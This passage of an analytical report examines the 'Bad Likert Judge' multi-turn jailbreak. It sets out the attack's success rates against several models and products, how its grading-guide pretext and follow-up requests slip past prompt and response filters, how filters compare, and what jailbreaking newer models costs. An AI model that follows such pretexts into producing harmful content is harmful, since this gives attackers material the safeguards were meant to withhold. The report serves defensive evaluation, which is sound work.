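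Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 requests that were more clearly harmful and an ordinary level of randomness. No request succeeded when they sent it to Llama 2 once, but when they sent each one 100 times, their language-model judge found at least one success for half of them.

Bad Likert Judge involves far fewer attempts than that. For three independent direct requests to match the attack's 77.7% success rate on Model 1, each would have to succeed about 39% of the time, and Unit 42 measured 0%. Extra attempts can't explain a gap that large on Model 1, nor can they explain the gaps on Models 2 to 4.

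Direct requests to Model 6, by contrast, worked 59.4% of the time. By the same formula, the chance of at least one success would be 84% with two attempts and 93% with three. Bad Likert Judge reached 87.6%. The formula overestimates these chances because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, but asking again might still explain much of Model 6's rise.

Zhang and colleagues found that some attacks depend more than others on extra messages and restarts. When they cut the limit to 10 messages and barred restarts, the XTeaming attack's success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 76.6% to 45.3%, while Crescendo's fell only from 61.0% to 57.9%.

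A longer conversation doesn't always help the attacker. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate was 55 points higher in the multi-turn tests, but Nova Lite's was 35 points lower.

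## How far content filters and newer models resist it

When Unit 42 ran Bad Likert Judge again with content filters on, the attack's success rate fell by about nine-tenths.

### What filters can catch at each stage

A prompt filter checks a message before it reaches the model, and a response filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Because either can stop an attack, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both filters and produces a harmful answer.

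In Bad Likert Judge, the first message contains the most evidence for a prompt filter, because the marking guide names the subject and describes the top grade. A filter might still reasonably let it through, since a guide to grading insults is not itself an insult. The later messages ask only for samples or for a longer version of one, so a filter that checks each message on its own has almost nothing to flag in them and would need the earlier messages too.

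The model's first answer only agrees to do the grading, so it contains nothing for a response filter to catch. The harmful text appears in the next answer. The grading pretext should not affect a filter that judges only the text, but if the filter gives the whole answer a single score, the milder samples might make the harmful ones harder to detect.

### What the 89.2 figure means

Unit 42 turned on every prompt and response filter offered by the AI services it used, at the strongest setting. It reports that this cut the attack success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points. That is impossible, because no model's average was above 87.6% before the filters were turned on.

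The number makes sense as a relative reduction, which is how SC Media reports it. SC Media gives an average success rate of 71.6% for the attack without filters, which the reduction would lower to about 7.7%. Unit 42's own figures, excluding system prompt leakage, average 75%, which would fall to 8.1%. Either way, about one attempt in twelve or thirteen still succeeded with filters on.

That is lower than the average of about 12% for direct requests without filters. But Unit 42 gives no success rate for direct requests with filters on, so it is unclear whether Bad Likert Judge still had any advantage over asking directly.

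The true remaining success rate could be lower than 8%, because an evaluator's false positives make up a larger share of the successes it counts when real ones are rare. But a persistent attacker could succeed more often by rewording a blocked message and trying again. Unit 42 acknowledges that determined attackers could find ways around the filters, but does not describe any attempt to adapt the technique to them.

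### Prompt filters and response filters compared

Unit 42 reports only the combined effect of the two kinds of filter, which is little help to a company that runs just one. Its researchers later tested each kind separately on three unnamed cloud platforms, finishing by March 2025. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* describes the test, which used the same underlying model on every platform and set all the safety filters to their strictest level.

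The researchers sent 123 single-message jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless prompts. When they switched off the prompt filters to test the response filters alone, the model itself refused 109 of the jailbreak prompts, leaving 14 for the response filters to deal with.

| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked by prompt filter | Harmless prompts blocked by prompt filter | Remaining cases stopped by response filter |
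|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 9 of 14 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 13 of 14 |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 8 of 14 |

A response filter as good as Platform 2's could have produced the whole 89.2% reduction without a prompt filter. The other two platforms' response filters could not have, although 14 cases are too few to rank the three with confidence.

On all three platforms, most of the jailbreaks that got past the prompt filter used role-play. Bad Likert Judge also gives the model a role, as a judge, which might help it get past filters too. But role-play may have accounted for most of the successes only because it was the most common disguise among the 123 prompts.

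Xin and colleagues included a multi-turn attack, Crescendo, in their tests of six filters. They started with 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. The table shows how often each filter flagged these plain requests, and how often it flagged the prompt or the response when Crescendo pursued the harmful ones on GPT-4o:

| Filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Crescendo prompts flagged | Crescendo responses flagged |
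|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% | 76% | 10% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 95% | 11% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 46% | 17% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 97% | Prompts only |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 98% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that filters can detect Crescendo effectively despite its gradual escalation. However, every filter flagged Crescendo prompts at almost exactly the same rate as plain harmful requests. Crescendo prompts should be harder to recognise, because the harmful request is disguised across several messages. The filters may have checked something close to the original request instead of the disguised messages. If so, the result is weak evidence of how a prompt filter would handle a real Crescendo conversation, or one that uses Bad Likert Judge.

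The results for filtering responses are less encouraging. A GPT-4 judge counted 43% of the Crescendo attacks on GPT-4o as successful, but Llama Guard flagged only 11% of the responses, so it caught at most about a quarter of the successful attacks. Xin and colleagues also used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a filter. It flagged 39% of the responses and could have caught nearly all the successful attacks. The judge may have overcounted successes, but the gap between Llama Guard and o3 shows that detection depends heavily on the choice of response filter.

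That choice also affects cost and speed. Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds per case, while o3 took about 7 seconds and cost roughly one cent.

### The cost of strict filters

A filter's detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, the share of harmless text it blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak. In Xin and colleagues' test, Prompt Guard flagged all the harmful requests, but it also flagged all the harmless ones.

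Unit 42 acknowledges that filters produce both false positives and false negatives, but it did not measure false positives in its Bad Likert Judge test. Its later comparison of platforms suggests that false positives can be common at the strictest setting. Platform 3 blocked 131 of the 1,000 harmless prompts, including 95 mathematics questions and 25 requests to review computer code. Platform 2 blocked only six and stopped almost as many jailbreaks as Platform 3, so good detection doesn't require a high false-positive rate.

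Those 1,000 prompts were mostly everyday requests. Xin and colleagues' harmless requests are a harder test because each shares a topic with a harmful request. Every filter except Prompt Guard blocked between 5% and 14% of them. One wrongly blocked request was for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved over recent decades.

Content filters are a bigger problem for content moderators and safety researchers. A moderation team might want sample texts at several levels of severity to train staff or test a classifier. Its messages to the model could be almost identical to those in a Bad Likert Judge attack. Even an accurate filter would have to allow both or block both if it checked only the text. Researchers who use a model to grade jailbreaks face a similar problem because they must include harmful responses in their prompts.

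A better classifier would not solve this, because the difference is who is asking and what they plan to do with the text. An operator could instead give approved staff a separate service with looser filters. All three platforms Unit 42 compared let customers adjust filter sensitivity.

Filtering can cause very little disruption for ordinary users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses two classifiers in sequence and adds 3.5% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic tested it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a "shadow deployment", which records a system's decisions without enforcing them. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower.

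Attackers also tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all eight forbidden questions in a set. None of their methods got the model to answer all eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The 0.05% is a share of all traffic, most of which presumably had nothing to do with forbidden subjects, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% to 14% that Xin and colleagues measured on sensitive topics. It also doesn't measure how often the system would block a moderator.

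### Consumer products in late 2024

People usually use language models through finished products, whose makers choose their own safeguards. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports a test of 17 such products, with results current as of 10 November 2024. The researchers chose them from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's list of the 50 most popular and did not name them.

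The researchers tested each product by hand on its website, using the default model. For each of eight goals, they tried six single-turn strategies and two multi-turn ones, Bad Likert Judge and Crescendo. Five of the goals were to generate harmful content, such as malware or hateful text, and three were to leak private data. Each strategy had five prompts, and the researchers sent each prompt five times. They then read the responses to decide which attacks had worked.

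In the product test, Bad Likert Judge succeeded in 45.9% of attempts to get harmful content, far above the roughly 8% that still succeeded in Unit 42's filter test. The products may have used weaker filters than the strictest ones available, perhaps to avoid annoying customers. But the two tests also differed in their models, prompts and criteria for success, so filters may not explain the whole gap. The product test also took place before Unit 42 published the technique, so the products' makers had not yet had a chance to respond to it.

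Crescendo succeeded in 43.2% of attempts, 2.7 percentage points less than Bad Likert Judge. Unit 42 made 2,125 attempts with each technique, which would give the gap a margin of error of about 3 points if the attempts were independent. They were not, because each technique had only five prompts per goal, repeated across all the products. A slightly better set of Crescendo prompts could have reversed the order. Unit 42 also invented Bad Likert Judge and may have been more practised at writing prompts for it.

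Storytelling, which hides the request inside a piece of fiction and needs only one message, was more successful than either. It worked in 52.1% to 73.9% of attempts, depending on the goal. Even the lowest of those rates is higher than Bad Likert Judge's average.

Unit 42 nevertheless concluded that multi-turn strategies generally work better for harmful content, because their average was about 20 points higher. It compared two multi-turn strategies, which the researchers had picked as the most effective, with six varied single-turn ones. The six included "Do Anything Now", which rarely worked any more, and a trick that makes the model repeat a word thousands of times, which is mainly a way to extract training data. Unit 42 acknowledges that its selection may have biased the comparison.

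System prompts were much harder to get. Bad Likert Judge succeeded in two of 425 attempts (0.5%), and Crescendo never succeeded. This fits the six-model test, where Bad Likert Judge failed to extract a system prompt from five of the models.

### The DeepSeek demonstration

In January 2025, Unit 42 tested one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of a larger one. Unit 42 said it had no reason to think DeepSeek's web-hosted versions would respond differently, but it published examples only from the distilled model.

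The article refers to "significant bypass rates" but gives no numbers, so it is best read as a demonstration that the attack can work. It also shows how much follow-up messages can matter, since the model's first answer was too general to be useful to an attacker and it gave specific material only after the researchers asked for more. On the three-level scale from Unit 42's earlier test, that first answer would probably have received the middle grade and counted as a failed attack.

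### Newer models

No one appears to have published a test of Bad Likert Judge on the leading models of 2026. The results below come from other attacks, so they show how well these models resist jailbreaks in general.

Cisco's comparison of 15 models, published in May 2026, left out content filters. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate, at 7.89%, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, at 88.30%. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved its rate, to 43.47%.

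Crescendo had an average success rate of 20.04% across the models, the lowest of the five types of multi-turn attack that Cisco compared. Role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. Bad Likert Judge might not have a success rate close to Crescendo's on these models, even though the two did about equally well on the 17 consumer products. Newer models may have improved more against one technique than the other, and developers have had since the end of 2024 to train their models against Bad Likert Judge.

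*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three newer Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. One attack used tree search, in which an attacking model writes many versions of a prompt, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. Another rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive. A response counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

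| Model | Tree search | Persuasion | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three and the easiest to jailbreak. Franco used a newer attacking model against it than against the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a company can't assume that upgrading to the latest version will make its product harder to jailbreak.

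The persuasion results are probably more relevant to Bad Likert Judge, which also relies on a plausible reason for the request. The models differed most in how well they resisted that kind of pressure. Attacks that only disguised the text, for example by encoding it, almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, the two models tested against them.

Fable 5's attack success rate under tree search was low largely because the model often returned no answer. It answered only 56.1% of the attempts across both attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search attempts that got an answer, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Empty replies give an attacker nothing to use, but they also fail moderators with legitimate requests.

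Franco left out the filters and monitoring that surround a model in a finished product, and expects they would lower the success rates further. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers these safeguards as well as models' own refusals. The nonprofit's researchers estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

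They found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and $58 was enough to find an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. These estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI found that expertise could increase the number of working jailbreaks tenfold for some models.
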